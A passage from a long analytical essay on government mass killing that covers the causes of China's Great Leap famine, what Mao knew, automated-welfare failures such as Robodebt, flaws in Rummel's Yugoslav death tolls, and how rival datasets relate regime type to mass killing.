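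The state took grain from each region according to a quota. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, examined how these quotas worked in 19 provinces. They estimated that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside kept enough for 2,329 calories per person per day, almost three times the 804 they thought would prevent mass death. That threshold is very low. Bramall, in *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, puts subsistence at about 200 kilograms of grain a year, or nearly 2,000 calories a day at the conversion rate Meng and her co-authors used. Even by Bramall's standard, the countryside as a whole had enough food, so the problem must have been how that food was distributed within it.

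Meng and her co-authors found that more people died in the provinces that grew more grain per head, but only in the famine years. They argue that this happened because the state fixed each region's quota in advance from past harvests and aimed to leave just enough food for people to keep working. Suppose two regions each need 100 units of food. The state expects one to harvest 200 and the other 120, so it sets quotas of 100 and 20. If both harvests fall short by a fifth, the more fertile region harvests 160, hands over 100 and keeps 60, while the other harvests 96, hands over 20 and keeps 76.

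Because the harvest figures of the time were unreliable, Meng and her co-authors also reconstructed production from weather, soil, land area and population. They then checked the pattern in individual counties by counting how many people born in each year were still alive in 1990. They estimate that inflexible quotas account for 32 to 43 percent of the famine deaths, which would leave more than half to other causes.

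Their sample leaves out Sichuan, the province where most people died. Bramall found a real shortage there, with rural supplies down to 133 kilograms a head in 1959, mainly because the harvest had collapsed. Transport links and farming conditions did not explain why death rates varied between Sichuan's counties. He concludes that local officials' choices were decisive, as some evaded orders from above while others enforced them strictly.

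Starving peasants could not easily leave their villages. Household registration, which the government extended to the countryside in 1958, tied them there, and militiamen stopped those who fled. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where at least a million people died, the local party had the post office hold back more than 12,000 letters asking for help. City dwellers had ration coupons, and the leadership chose to feed them first. In Anhui province, Ó Gráda reports, the death rate rose by 260 percent in the towns and almost eightfold in the countryside.

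In the communes, whoever ran the kitchen decided who ate. Inspectors in one Sichuan county reported that officials had punished 80 percent of those who died by withholding food. Deaths like these count as democide whether or not Mao knew about them, because Rummel's definition includes local officials who impose conditions that kill. The dispute about Mao concerns the much larger number who starved because of quotas set in Beijing.

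### What Mao knew

The best case for holding Mao responsible is that he revived the Great Leap Forward after seeing what it did to people, even if he did not know everything from the start. According to Bernstein's *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), by late 1958 Mao was condemning officials who worked peasants to exhaustion without enough food, and he recognized that political pressure on those officials was a major cause of the abuse. When he revived the Leap after Lushan, he added an even harsher campaign against doubters. Bernstein concludes that Mao should have known the result would be as bad or worse, and wilfully ignored what he had learned.

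Dikötter, in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, goes further and argues that Mao knew how bad the famine was and pushed for more grain anyway. His most quoted evidence is the record of a meeting in Shanghai on 25 March 1959, where Mao said that when food runs short it is "better to let half of the people die" so that the rest can eat their fill. Anthony Garnaut, a historian of modern famines, argued in a 2013 article that Mao was speaking figuratively about industrial projects and wanted to cancel half of them so that the rest would have enough materials. That reading fits a meeting about the industrial plan, and it makes the quotation poor evidence that Mao decided to let peasants starve.

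Ó Gráda thinks Beijing took a long time to grasp the scale of the famine. Mao was visibly shaken in October 1960 when he read reports from Xinyang, and his deputy, Liu Shaoqi, understood how bad things were only after visiting his home village in 1961. Ó Gráda holds Mao responsible for the policies but adds that "reckless miscalculation and culpable ignorance" differ from deliberately or knowingly starving millions. Conduct of the kind Ó Gráda describes comes close to meeting Rummel's rule but falls short, because the rule requires officials to be knowing as well as reckless.

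The economists Fan, Xiong and Zhou tried to determine which levels of government knew about the famine. They had no direct record, so they looked at what each level did with the grain it controlled. Beijing decided how much grain left each province, and provincial officials decided how much of the grain they had collected to sell back to hungry villages. As early as 1959, provincial officials sold back more grain where the famine was worse, but Beijing did not start favouring the worst-hit provinces until 1961. The economists infer that provincial officials knew about the famine and Beijing did not.

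But a government that knew about the famine and did not care would have moved grain in the same way. Fan and his co-authors reply that Mao depended on peasant support, and that Beijing had cut quotas and sent grain after the floods of 1954 and 1956. That earlier relief shows that Beijing normally responded to bad harvests, but not that Mao would respond when the bad news was about his own campaign.

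A post on the economics blog EconLog (2011) argues that ignorance would not excuse Mao, because he punished people who brought bad news and so was to blame for not hearing it. The post compares this to "depraved indifference", a category of murder in American law. The comparison is persuasive as a moral judgement, but as a reading of Rummel it stretches the word "knowing" to include things that a ruler made sure he would not find out.

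The count depends heavily on when Mao's conduct became knowing. Fan and his co-authors put the deaths at about one million in 1958, 4.1 million in 1959, 10.1 million in 1960 and two million in 1961. None of the scholars in the table counted deaths from the date Mao knew, but such a count follows from their accounts of what he knew.

| Counting deaths from | Whose account fits this date | Deaths counted |
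|---|---|---|
| The start of the famine | Chang and Halliday | About 17 million |
| January 1960, after Mao had revived the Leap | Bernstein | About 12 million |
| January 1961, after the Xinyang reports | Ó Gráda | About 2 million |

Even the last figure is debatable, since the government was sending relief by 1961. The total is also uncertain, with published estimates running from 16.5 million to 45 million. Bernstein's account seems the best supported, and it would count most of the famine deaths as democide. Harff, whose category requires a policy meant to destroy a group, leaves the famine off her list.

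### Famine, democracy and a free press

The economist Amartya Sen claimed that no famine has ever taken place in a functioning democracy. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he argued that a free press and an opposition tell the government that people are starving, and elections give it a motive to act. Sen noted that Mao accepted the point about information in 1962, when he told party officials that without democracy leaders cannot know what is happening below them, but ignored the point about motive.

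Sen's rule has exceptions. Malawi had held multiparty elections since 1994, but hunger killed hundreds of people there, and perhaps thousands, in 2002. In 1988, perhaps 250,000 people died in a famine in southern Sudan, where an elected government was fighting a war and arming militias that raided villages. Sen's defenders can reasonably say that neither democracy was functioning well, as long as their test of a functioning democracy isn't just whether it prevents famine.

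The Irish famine of the 1840s shows that information is not enough to prevent mass death without a motive to act on it. Newspapers reported the famine in detail and Irish members sat in the British Parliament, yet about a million people died. Few of the hungry could vote, and most members of Parliament answered to voters in Britain.

Democracies also tolerate deaths that happen slowly. Sen and his fellow economist Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that India's higher ordinary death rate led to more extra deaths every eight years or so than China's famine had in total. A famine makes news and embarrasses ministers, but chronic hunger often does neither. Elections and a free press are therefore probably better safeguards against sudden mass death than against steady neglect.

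### What better surveillance would have changed

Satellite images and automated crop monitoring could have shown Beijing within weeks that the 1958 harvest was far below 375 million tonnes. This might have saved many lives, since China's unelected government had sent help when it learned of crop failures during the floods of 1954 and 1956. Accurate figures would probably have done the most good in early 1959, when Mao had already accepted a partial retreat and most leaders wanted to extend it.

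Better sensors would have helped less after Lushan. Peng had told Mao that officials were inflating the harvest, and Mao had ruined him for it. China did have some accurate figures. The head of the National Bureau of Statistics advised provincial directors to report whatever pleased their leaders and to keep the real numbers in case Beijing later asked for them. Better sensors would not have made it safer for officials to hand over those numbers. AI might have let Mao bypass his officials altogether, but he would still have had to want information that discredited his campaign.

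The same technology would also have made survival harder. Dikötter, in *Key Arguments*, emphasizes that people stayed alive by hiding food, stealing, smuggling and tricking the state. Villages understated how much land they farmed, and those that grew turnips or sweet potatoes did better because grain collectors took less interest in root crops. Satellites could have measured every field. Face recognition at stations and phone tracking could have caught migrants who slipped past the militia. Automated censorship could have stopped appeals for help more thoroughly than the Xinyang post office did. Even some official relief depended on secrecy. Provincial leaders largely kept to themselves how much grain they were selling back to the villages, and Beijing might have taken that grain too if it had known.

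AI-enabled control could therefore have shortened the famine or made it deadlier, depending on what Mao wanted. A government can collect data that shows its rulers what is happening without building the accountability that gives them a reason to care and protects the people who report to them. An assessor should treat even excellent monitoring of food supplies as a safeguard only if someone outside the leadership can see the results and act on them.

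### What the neglect clause asks of an assessment today

Deaths by neglect count as democide only if a government controls something people need to live, and its officials know that people are dying as a result and carry on regardless. An assessor can start with control over food, aid, medicine, movement and payments. The most important question is whether people have another way to get what the state withholds. In rural China in 1959, the state had banned private grain stores and private trade, and militiamen had blocked the roads. Meng and her co-authors note that when officials began to ignore black-market trading and let peasants plant sweet potatoes for themselves again, it helped keep people alive until the next harvest. A payment system that can block a person's purchases everywhere, or a phone-based travel pass that officials can cancel remotely, could cut people off from such alternatives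 more completely than the militiamen did.

Knowledge is harder to establish, partly because a government that controls the means of survival often controls the death records too. *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine* (Garnaut, 2014) describes how Chinese party journals promoted a mathematician who argued from 2013 that fewer than 2.5 million people had died and that the other reported deaths were errors in the household registers. The government banned a book by the journalist Yang Jisheng that put the toll at 36 million. An assessor therefore has to ask who records causes of death, and whether a doctor can write "starvation" on a certificate without being punished.

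Australia's Robodebt scheme, a well-documented failure of automated welfare, shows how these questions apply to software. Between 2015 and 2019 the government took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared it with the income they had reported each fortnight while claiming benefits. People with irregular earnings could appear to owe money when they did not, and they had to disprove the debt themselves. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

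A royal commission investigated who had known. It reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. Ministers and senior officials could have stopped the scheme at any time, but it ran until a court challenge in November 2019. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after learning of their debts.

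Robodebt was not democide. Officials had reason to know that the scheme was unlawful, but that does not mean they knew it would kill people. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and the commission did not find that anyone had foreseen these deaths and accepted them. However, one of the mothers spoke to the press within weeks of her son's death in January 2017, and from then on officials had reason to find out whether the demands were driving people to suicide.

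The clause would apply more readily to a system that withholds food. In 2017 officials in the Indian state of Jharkhand cancelled ration cards that households had not linked to Aadhaar, the national biometric identity number. An eleven-year-old girl, Santoshi Kumari, died that September after her family went months without rations. Her mother said she had starved, while state officials blamed malaria. One disputed death isn't democide either without evidence that officials knew the cancellations were killing people. But the publicity made it much harder for them to claim ignorance if more people died in the same way.

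A faulty database match that cuts off a family's rations is at first only an error. If officials learn that many of the cut-offs are wrong and still leave families without food during their appeals, the officials are negligent. If someone with the authority to restore the rations then learns that people are dying and leaves the system running, the deaths from then on meet Rummel's test for democide.

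Automation makes it harder to establish who knew that people were starving. A computer may record that 5,000 households have stopped collecting food without any official seeing the record, and unread data is not knowledge in Rummel's sense. Investigators would need to find complaints, briefings or automatic alerts that reached a person who could have acted. They should also check whether officials switched off the alerts or closed the appeals office to avoid hearing about deaths. Officials who did that would be in much the same position as Mao after Lushan, and counting the deaths as democide would be easier to justify if those officials had already received a warning.

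## Yugoslavia under Tito and the reliability of the death tolls

Rummel estimated that the communist government of Josip Broz Tito murdered 1,072,000 people in Yugoslavia. Later estimates are closer to 150,000. Rummel used the same procedure for every regime he studied, so an error of this size raises doubts about his other tolls and about the power thesis, which he tested with them. Some of the best evidence on Yugoslavia became available only after communist rule ended, so similar evidence might never be released under a government that stays in power permanently.

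### How Rummel arrived at a toll

In *Death by Government*, Rummel (1994) explained how he combined published estimates. He divided a regime's killing into types, such as summary executions and deaths in prison, and settled on a low and a high figure for each. He then added the lows to get a minimum toll for the regime and the highs to get a maximum. He thought the true toll was very unlikely to be below the sum of all the lowest estimates or above the sum of all the highest.

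This method needs extreme estimates, so Rummel took figures from governments and from their enemies. His references include works that he said "no self-respecting scholar would normally list". Using such sources is defensible when the aim is to find the lowest and highest possible death tolls.

The mid-estimate is harder to defend. Rummel chose it by judgement, after reading about the events, considering where each estimate came from and consulting the best specialist works he could find in English. His totals look exact because he added up the mid-estimates, as he did the lows and highs. His toll of 35,236,000 for communist China, for example, is the sum of many rough figures. He wrote that he would be amazed if later research came within 10 percent of his totals. Even for the Holocaust, after more than forty-five years of research in captured archives, he found a gap of 41 percent between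 the lowest and highest of the best estimates. For Yugoslavia, his figure seems to be about seven times too high.

### The Yugoslav table

Germany and its allies invaded Yugoslavia in 1941. The Ustasha, a Croatian fascist movement, ran a puppet state that massacred Serbs, Jews and Roma. Tito's communist Partisans and the Chetniks, who were mostly Serbian royalists, fought the occupiers and each other. Rummel began his count for Tito's government in June 1944, when the royal government in exile recognized it. He attributed another 100,000 earlier murders to the Partisans.

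The killing peaked around the end of the war. In May 1945 a long column of Croatian soldiers and civilians, along with some Slovenes and Serbs, tried to surrender to the British at Bleiburg, just inside Austria. The British disarmed them and handed them over to the Partisans. In the following weeks the Partisans killed many of them, some on forced marches and others by shooting them beside anti-tank trenches.

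In *Statistics Of Yugoslavia's Democide*, Rummel added together separate tolls for "collaborators" and other opponents, Croats, camp prisoners, ethnic Germans, prisoners of war and several smaller groups. The same victim could appear in his sources as a Croat, a collaborator and a camp prisoner. Rummel had no data on how often this happened, so he assumed a rate. For Croats, he assumed that he had already counted 75 percent of the people in the low estimate, 50 percent in the middle one and 25 percent in the high one, so he added only the remaining 25, 50 and 75 percent to his total.

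Rummel also had to assume how many people died in the camps, because he found only two estimates. He took prisoner numbers and assumed that 1, 2.5 or 5 percent of prisoners died each year until 1955, and half those rates from 1956 to 1965. This gave between 17,000 and 206,000 deaths. He called the rates very conservative, since the usual low estimate for Stalin's camps was 10 percent a year. But he had little evidence from Yugoslavia that even the lowest rate was right.

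The categories added up to between 585,000 and 2,130,000 deaths. Rummel's mid-estimate of 1,072,000 consisted of about 500,000 people killed before the war ended and about 570,000 killed afterwards.

Rummel had reason to doubt this result, because the three published estimates of the total that he had found were all below his minimum of 585,000. He set them aside because two covered only part of the killing and the third gave no basis for its figure. Yet in the same table he kept a claim that the Chetniks had killed 500,000 Croats, although its author had not explained it and he could find no other figure close to it. He considered the claim improbable, but he used it as his high estimate and set the mid-estimate at a fifth of it, so it affected the figure he published.

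Rummel also compared his figures with estimates he had collected of the total war dead, which ranged from 1.6 to 2 million. His own mid-estimates for murders by all sides and deaths in battle added up to about 2.6 million for the war years. He said the estimates of total war dead might have missed some kinds of killing.

Many of those estimates were close to 1.7 million, but they were probably not independent. The Yugoslav government had announced 1.7 million dead after the war, when it was seeking reparations. In 1947 the statistician Vladeta Vučković arrived at the same number for the country's total demographic loss, which includes children who were never born. Later writers confused the demographic loss with the number of deaths, which made the figure look better supported than it was.

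Rummel's last check used the population deficit, the difference between the population a country would have had without the killing and its actual population. He projected the 1941 population forward to 1965 and found a deficit larger than all the deaths he had estimated. This reassured him, but the result depends heavily on the growth rate. He gives a rate of 1.3 percent a year before the war and about 1.1 percent in the 1960s. For a country of 16 million people, the choice between these rates changes the 1965 projection by about a million, nearly as many people as he thought Tito's government had killed.

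### Dulić's audit

The historian Tomislav Dulić examined the sources behind this table and concluded in *Tito's Slaughterhouse* (2004) that Rummel's estimates came largely from hearsay and from unscholarly claims by highly biased authors. *Death by Government*, for example, cites a young Partisan defector who reported that executioners near the Slovenian town of Kočevje had boasted of killing 30,000 to 40,000 people in eight days. The defector may well have told the truth about what he heard, but the executioners had no reason to count carefully.

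Dulić also found that the mid-estimates were much too high when judged against demographic research in the former Yugoslavia, and that they contradicted Rummel's own data on the population deficit. The demographers Bogoljub Kočović, a Serb, and Vladimir Žerjavić, a Croat, had separately estimated how many people Yugoslavia should have had at its March 1948 census. Both found that the actual population was about two million lower. Fewer births and higher ordinary mortality during the war accounted for about 330,000 of the shortfall, and emigration for roughly 650,000. That left about a million violent deaths caused by all sides, including soldiers killed in battle and most victims of the Partisans' postwar reprisals.

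Rummel attributed more than a million deaths to Tito's government alone. His mid-estimates for all sides, including battle deaths, came to 3.2 million, and few of those deaths happened after the 1948 census. Demographers have to guess at growth rates and emigration, so their figure of a million is not exact. But for Rummel to be right, the expected population in 1948 would have to be over two million higher than either man calculated.

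Historians who have studied particular groups of victims reach much lower totals than Rummel's. Tufts University's case study of Yugoslavia draws on their work and puts the number killed between 1945 and 1948 at 120,000 to 140,000.

| Victims | Rummel | Tufts University |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnic Germans | At least 55,000 | 50,000–70,000, including Hungarians |
| Croats, Slovenes and Serbs caught fleeing at the end of the war | Possibly over 300,000 | 50,000–70,000 |
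| All victims of Tito's government | 1,072,000 (1944–1987) | 120,000–140,000 (1945–1948) |

The two nearly agree about the Germans, but they differ widely on how many people the Partisans killed as political enemies. Rummel covered a longer period, which explains only part of this difference, since Tufts finds that the mass killing was over by 1948. Even *Uncovering Tito's Hidden Crimes*, from Victims of Communism, an organization that campaigns to publicize such killings and has no motive to play down the toll, puts it at at least 150,000 for 1944 and 1945.

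### Why the errors did not cancel

Rummel assumed that overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out. Dulić objected that this assumption is unsafe, especially when the high and low estimates are far apart.

Suppose a government killed 70,000 people, and four writers put the toll at 40,000, 60,000, 80,000 and 100,000. The midpoint between the lowest and highest estimates is 70,000, so the errors cancel. If a fifth writer claims 600,000, the midpoint jumps to 320,000, more than four times the true toll. No low estimate could bring it back to 70,000, because that estimate would have to be minus 460,000, and a toll can't fall below zero. High estimates have no such limit. The median, the middle figure when all five are in order, would rise only to 80,000.

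Rummel used his judgement to choose a death toll for Tito below his range's midpoint of nearly 1.36 million. This removed some of the exaggeration, but even the low end of the range, 585,000, was about four times the later estimates.

Adding up many categories did not solve the problem either. Random errors partly cancel in a sum, but if the same exiles exaggerate every category by half, the total will also be too high by half. In the *Democratic Peace Q&A*, Rummel answered the charge of "garbage in, garbage out" by comparing his methods to removing static from an electronic signal, but static is random, whereas writers who hate a government tend to err in the same direction.

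A government that denies a massacre or forbids discussion of it may publish no estimate of the deaths, leaving its enemies' high estimates without low ones from its defenders to balance them. Portmann (2004), in *Communist Retaliation and Persecution on Yugoslav Territory During and After WWII*, notes that free scholarly debate about the communists' killings was impossible in socialist Yugoslavia. This left much of the subject to émigrés and foreign writers, and Rummel probably had few low figures to record.

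### Whether one bad case discredits the rest

Rummel replied to Dulić in the same journal and denied that the Yugoslav case had wider implications for his work. He had a point about the arithmetic, since Tito's supposed victims made up less than 1 percent of Rummel's world total of 169 million. His regressions use logarithms of the tolls, so correcting Tito's from 1,072,000 to 150,000 would move one regime's value from 6.0 to 5.2.

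In *A Reply to Rummel*, Dulić (2004) argued that the method was at fault, so the problem could affect any country for which Rummel had used similar sources. He added that Rummel had avoided the main criticism, which concerned the quality of the sources, and had offered no estimates of his own to counter Dulić's. But Dulić did not claim to have refuted the power thesis, and he left open whether better data would significantly change Rummel's results.

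Harff was more lenient, although she too had complained that Rummel almost always chose numbers close to the highest guesses. She argued that anyone comparing some 190 countries has to rely selectively on specialists and can't expect precision, and that the search for general patterns doesn't require it. She thought a first estimate should lean high because perpetrators rarely reveal what they did. She had put Cambodia's toll at 1.9 to 3 million, but lowered it after reading a CIA demographic study that suggested 1.2 to 1.3 million.

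Starting with high estimates is reasonable if researchers later correct them downwards, as Harff did. But Rummel's two largest revisions, for China's famine and for colonial rule, were both upward. Harff's broader defence works only if the errors have little to do with the type of government. If exiles exaggerated the tolls of communist regimes while few people counted the dead in colonies, Rummel's original data would make the link between power and killing look stronger than it was. The size of his colonial revision suggests that colonial deaths had been undercounted. Someone would have to repeat Dulić's audit on a sample of regimes, from democracies to totalitarian states, to find out how much these errors matter.

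### Counting the dead of a regime that does not fall

Rummel relied on defectors, exiles, censuses and archives that opened after a government collapsed. The evidence on Yugoslavia improved over time. In *Human losses of Croats in World War II*, Geiger (2012) traces the research from early, mostly arbitrary claims to demographic calculations and then to lists of named individuals.

Those lists depended on surviving records. In 2004 Portmann suspected that officials had destroyed or never archived the most sensitive Serbian files, or that the files were still undiscovered. A Serbian state commission has since named nearly 60,000 victims from secret police records, according to Victims of Communism. Because files are missing for Belgrade and several other cities, the organization puts the likely total for Serbia nearer 80,000. Search teams have found about 600 secret burial sites in Slovenia.

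A government that used AI-enabled control to stay in power indefinitely might never open its files. It could also falsify them more easily. The Yugoslav secret police kept paper records in many offices, and somebody had to find and burn each copy. An official with access to a central database could delete a prisoner from the arrest log, the camp register and the population register within minutes. Software could then check that the remaining records were still consistent.

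However, a police state needs accurate records for its own use. It can't monitor people it has erased from its files, and officials who falsify the only copy may lose track of their enemies' relatives. Such a government would probably keep a true set of records and show outsiders a false one. Researchers might obtain the true set, but only if someone copied it or the government fell.

Censuses have the same weakness. When the Soviet census of 1937 found millions fewer people than Stalin had expected, he suppressed it and had the officials in charge arrested. A future government could instead publish an invented census, but it would have to make the false figures agree with school enrolments, vaccine orders, migration figures held by other countries and its own later censuses. AI would make that easier, though the government could not alter the foreign records.

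Governments fabricated evidence about massacres long before AI. In 1944 a Soviet commission blamed Germany for the murder of Polish officers whom the Soviet secret police had shot at Katyn, and Moscow maintained this account until 1990. Generative AI makes it easy to produce thousands of fake documents, photographs and witnesses. To cast doubt on genuine reports of killings, a government could invent an atrocity, let exiles publicize it, and then expose the hoax. Its foreign enemies could fabricate massacres too. The disputed death toll in Iran already shows how hard it is to count the dead when a government controls access to the evidence.

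Satellite images give outsiders evidence that the government does not control. They can show a burnt village, a new camp or freshly dug trenches, and older images can show when each appeared. From these images, researchers can estimate how many bodies a burial site might hold, but can rarely tell who is buried there or how they died. Satellites might have detected the open trenches the Partisans used in 1945, but would have been less likely to detect bodies thrown into mountain ravines or the deaths of prisoners indoors over several months.

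Leaked databases can supply names, which satellite images can't. A single employee can now copy more files than a Yugoslav defector could have carried. But a forger could use AI to produce a convincing database, so its size and detail would prove little. Investigators would have to test it against facts that a forger would be unlikely to know, such as the date of a prisoner's last letter or an injury that only the family had seen.

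When researchers have several lists of victims, they can estimate how many people are on none of them. Suppose a church has the names of 4,000 dead, a human rights group has 3,000, and 600 names appear on both. The human rights group has therefore found 15 percent of the people on the church's list. If it found the same share of all victims, its 3,000 names are 15 percent of the total:

**Estimated total = (4,000 × 3,000) ÷ 600 = 20,000**

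The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. If both organizations worked mainly in the capital, their lists would overlap more. With 1,200 shared names, the estimate would drop to 10,000, even if the true toll was still 20,000. The method also misses people who had no chance of appearing on either list, for example because their whole village died with them.

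Researchers usually compare three or more lists to reduce these problems, but their estimates can still differ. Peru's truth commission used this approach in 2003 for the country's war with the Shining Path guerrillas. It had reports of about 24,000 dead and estimated 69,000 in all. In 2019 the economist Silvio Rendon reanalysed the data and estimated about 48,000. The difference is large, but much smaller than the one between Rummel's estimate for Yugoslavia and those of later researchers.

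Fabricated names would be a more serious threat to this method. If a government secretly added 3,000 invented victims to the human rights group's list, the list would double to 6,000 names, the overlap would stay at 600, and the estimate would double to 40,000. The government could then show that some of the supposed dead were alive or had never existed, and use this to dismiss the whole count. Investigators can guard against this by recording who reported each death and by storing dated copies of the lists abroad before anyone has a reason to tamper with them. They should also publish the number of confirmed deaths separately, so that errors in the estimate don't cast doubt on it.

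In some countries, nobody outside the government will have a list of victims. A government that hid its killings completely would count as harmless in Rummel's data, and if it was also very powerful, it would look like evidence against the power thesis. Anyone who adds future regimes to his data should record such a toll as unknown.

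## Rival datasets and whether regime type still matters

Researchers have tested the link between power and killing on several datasets besides Rummel's. Regime type predicts mass killing well in some and hardly at all in others, partly because the datasets count different deaths. They differ most over whether to count people who die in camps, in forced labour or from hunger. Those deaths depend heavily on how much of daily life a government controls, so the choice of dataset affects how dangerous AI-enabled control looks.

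### One model, two lists

Wayman and Tago (2010), in *Explaining the onset of mass killing, 1949-87*, ran the same analysis on Rummel's democide data and on Harff's list of genocides and politicides. Each observation was one state in one year. They used a Cox proportional hazard model, which estimates how much a condition raises or lowers the chance that killing begins at a given time, if it has not begun already. They tested economic development, several types of war and lesser unrest, and regime type.

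This design avoids a weakness of Rummel's regressions, which treated a regime's whole lifetime as one observation. But it ignores scale, so the start of a campaign that kills a few thousand people counts as much as the start of Khmer Rouge rule.

Regime type generally had a significant effect on the onset of democide but not of geno-politicide. Hoeffler (2016), in *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities*, a survey of the statistical research, adds that the model's indicators for democracy or autocracy and for communist rule were significant only with Rummel's data.

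Wayman and Tago trace the difference to the definitions. Harff's definition of geno-politicide requires a sustained policy intended to destroy a communal or political group, in whole or in part. She sets no minimum death toll, and counts the killing of about 900 Baha'is in Iran as genocide. Rummel also counts indiscriminate killing that singles out no group. A government that works a mixed population of prisoners to death has committed democide, but not necessarily geno-politicide. Wayman and Tago conclude that autocracies, especially communist ones, are more prone to indiscriminate killing than to destroying particular groups.

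The small number of cases may also have contributed. Harff's 2003 list has only 29 episodes that began between 1955 and 1987, so a real effect of regime type could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

The two lists differ widely on China. For 1959, Harff's list has one Chinese entry, the repression in Tibet, with 65,000 dead. It omits the Great Leap famine, which by most estimates killed more than 16 million people. Rummel eventually put the famine's toll at 38 million, well above Harff's highest estimate of 22 million for all genocides and politicides since 1945. However, the famine can't explain Wayman and Tago's result, because Rummel's original data left it out, and adding deaths to a regime that was already killing would not create a new onset.

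### Harff's 126 crises

Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust*, asked the narrower question of what determines whether geno-politicide follows once a country is in civil war or its regime has collapsed. The CIA commissioned the study in 1998 as part of President Clinton's effort to develop early warning of genocide. Harff examined 126 such crises, known as state failures, that began between 1955 and 1997. Geno-politicide began in 35 of them.

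She measured conditions a year before the killing started and estimated how each one changed the odds of geno-politicide, meaning the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. Six conditions remained in her final model.

| Condition | Comparison | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | Partial or full democracy | 3.50 |
| Earlier geno-politicide since 1955 | None | 3.39 |
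| Little foreign trade relative to the economy | Much foreign trade | 2.58 |
| Rulers drawn mainly from an ethnic minority | Rulers represent most or all groups | 2.56 |
| Exclusionary ideology | No such ideology | 2.55 |
| Much political upheaval in the previous 15 years | Little upheaval | 1.70 |

An exclusionary ideology justifies persecuting or eliminating certain categories of people. Harff's coding covers strict Marxism-Leninism, government by Islamic law, rigid anticommunism, doctrines of ethnic superiority, and secular nationalism that bars religious movements from politics.

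In her model, a failing state with none of the six conditions has a 2.8 percent chance of geno-politicide, and autocracy alone raises this to 9 percent. In a state with much upheaval and little trade, autocracy raises the chance from 11 to 30 percent. With all six conditions, it is 90 percent. These estimates are imprecise. For example, the confidence interval for the 30 percent estimate runs from 16 to 50 percent.

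Autocracy has the largest odds ratio in Harff's model, although Wayman and Tago found no significant regime effect using her list of geno-politicides. Part of the reason may be that Harff sampled only crises. She notes that partial democracies, especially poor ones, are more likely than autocracies to fall into crisis. Suppose that 1,000 years of partial democracy produce 40 crises, of which 5 percent lead to geno-politicide, while 1,000 years of autocracy produce 20 crises, of which 10 percent do. Both regime types would then have two geno-politicides per 1,000 years. A comparison of all years would show no difference, but a comparison of crises would make autocracy look twice as dangerous. Wayman and Tago's model included war and unrest, which should remove some of this effect, so Harff's sample is probably not the whole explanation.

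Harff's model correctly classified 26 of the 35 geno-politicides, or 74 percent, and 66 of the 91 other crises, so 25 of its 51 warnings were false. She tested the model on the same crises she used to fit it, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

The model's nine missed cases include Chile in 1973 and the Philippines in 1972. It missed them because both countries were still democracies a year before the killing. Augusto Pinochet then overthrew Chile's elected government, and Ferdinand Marcos declared martial law in the Philippines. Data on each country's institutions from a year earlier therefore gave little information about the ruler who carried out the killing.

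All of Harff's probabilities apply only after a crisis has begun. This was reasonable for her purpose, since all but one of the 37 episodes on her list happened during or just after political upheaval, but it means her model gives no probability for a stable police state. It also doesn't cover mass death in peacetime, such as China's famine.

### Guerrillas and rivals

Krain (1997), in *State-Sponsored Mass Murder*, compared concentrated power and openings as predictors of geno-politicide. Openings are events, such as civil wars and unconstitutional changes of government, that give rulers a chance to eliminate their opponents. Openings better predicted both the onset of geno-politicide and its severity, and civil war was the most consistent predictor of onset.

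The finding about onset is less damaging to the power thesis than it looks. If a regime's power has been the same for thirty years, it can't explain why killing began in a particular year. Rummel distinguished a regime's lasting structure from the occasion for democide, such as a war or revolt that gives rulers an excuse to kill. The finding about severity is harder to reconcile with his view, because he expected the amount of killing to rise steeply as power became absolute.

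In a 2004 article, which Hoeffler summarizes, the political scientists Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay looked for mass killings with over 50,000 victims in 147 wars fought between 1945 and 2000. These were more likely when a government faced guerrillas, particularly strong ones with wide civilian support. Democracy had only a small effect. Guerrillas rely on civilians for food, shelter and information, so an army that can't defeat the fighters directly may attack the people who sustain them. It may kill whole villages partly because it can't tell who is helping the enemy.

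Guerrilla war does not explain the mass killings in Rwanda or Cambodia, where governments killed people in areas they already controlled. *Genocidal Consolidation* (van der Maat 2020) lists 31 campaigns since 1945 that killed at least 10,000 civilians a year. Nineteen were directed against guerrillas. Van der Maat argues that leaders used the other twelve to defeat rivals within their own regimes.

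According to this theory, a leader who fears a coup can't safely arrest a rival who commands troops. Instead, the leader arms militias the rival does not control and has them attack an ethnic, religious or class group outside the regime. Local officials must then help, stand aside or resist, and their choice reveals whose side they are on. The leader removes those who resist and, once the rival has lost his local supporters, purges the rival too. In Rwanda in 1994, officials resisted the genocide most strongly where a reformist Hutu faction dominated. As militias arrived from neighbouring districts, many officials gave in or stepped down, and within two weeks the extremists controlled all the territory the government held.

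This contradicts part of Rummel's thesis, because a ruler with absolute power has no rivals to defeat and so no need for this kind of killing. But the theory also depends on regime type, because it applies where politicians who lose power may be killed. That is rare in a working democracy, and van der Maat found no such campaign in a democratic state.

Mao's Great Leap Forward is one of the twelve campaigns, but it fits the theory poorly. Although his purge of Peng Dehuai forced other leaders to take sides, most of the victims starved, and they did not belong to a group that militias had been told to attack.

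van der Maat (2024), in *Elite Rivalry, Mass Killing and Genocide in Authoritarian Regimes*, argues that mass killing is a rational response to such rivalry and not ideological. The earlier article had accepted that ideology plays some part, for example in deciding whom the militias attack. Harff's results for exclusionary ideology fit that more moderate position better.

If leaders kill partly to learn which officials are loyal, AI that monitors officials' messages could give them the same information without a massacre. Monitoring would not provide the other benefits van der Maat describes, such as an armed following that owes its position to the leader.

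### Killing by governments and by rebels

Lists that combine killings by governments and rebels can hide the effect of regime type. In *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset*, Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues (2020) identified 201 episodes of targeted mass killing between 1946 and 2017. In each, an organized armed force directly killed at least 25 noncombatants in a year because they belonged to a particular political, ethnic or religious group. The killers had to intend to destroy the group or to make its members fear for its survival. The low threshold includes campaigns that ended before they became genocides, possibly because outsiders intervened, as in East Timor in 1999.

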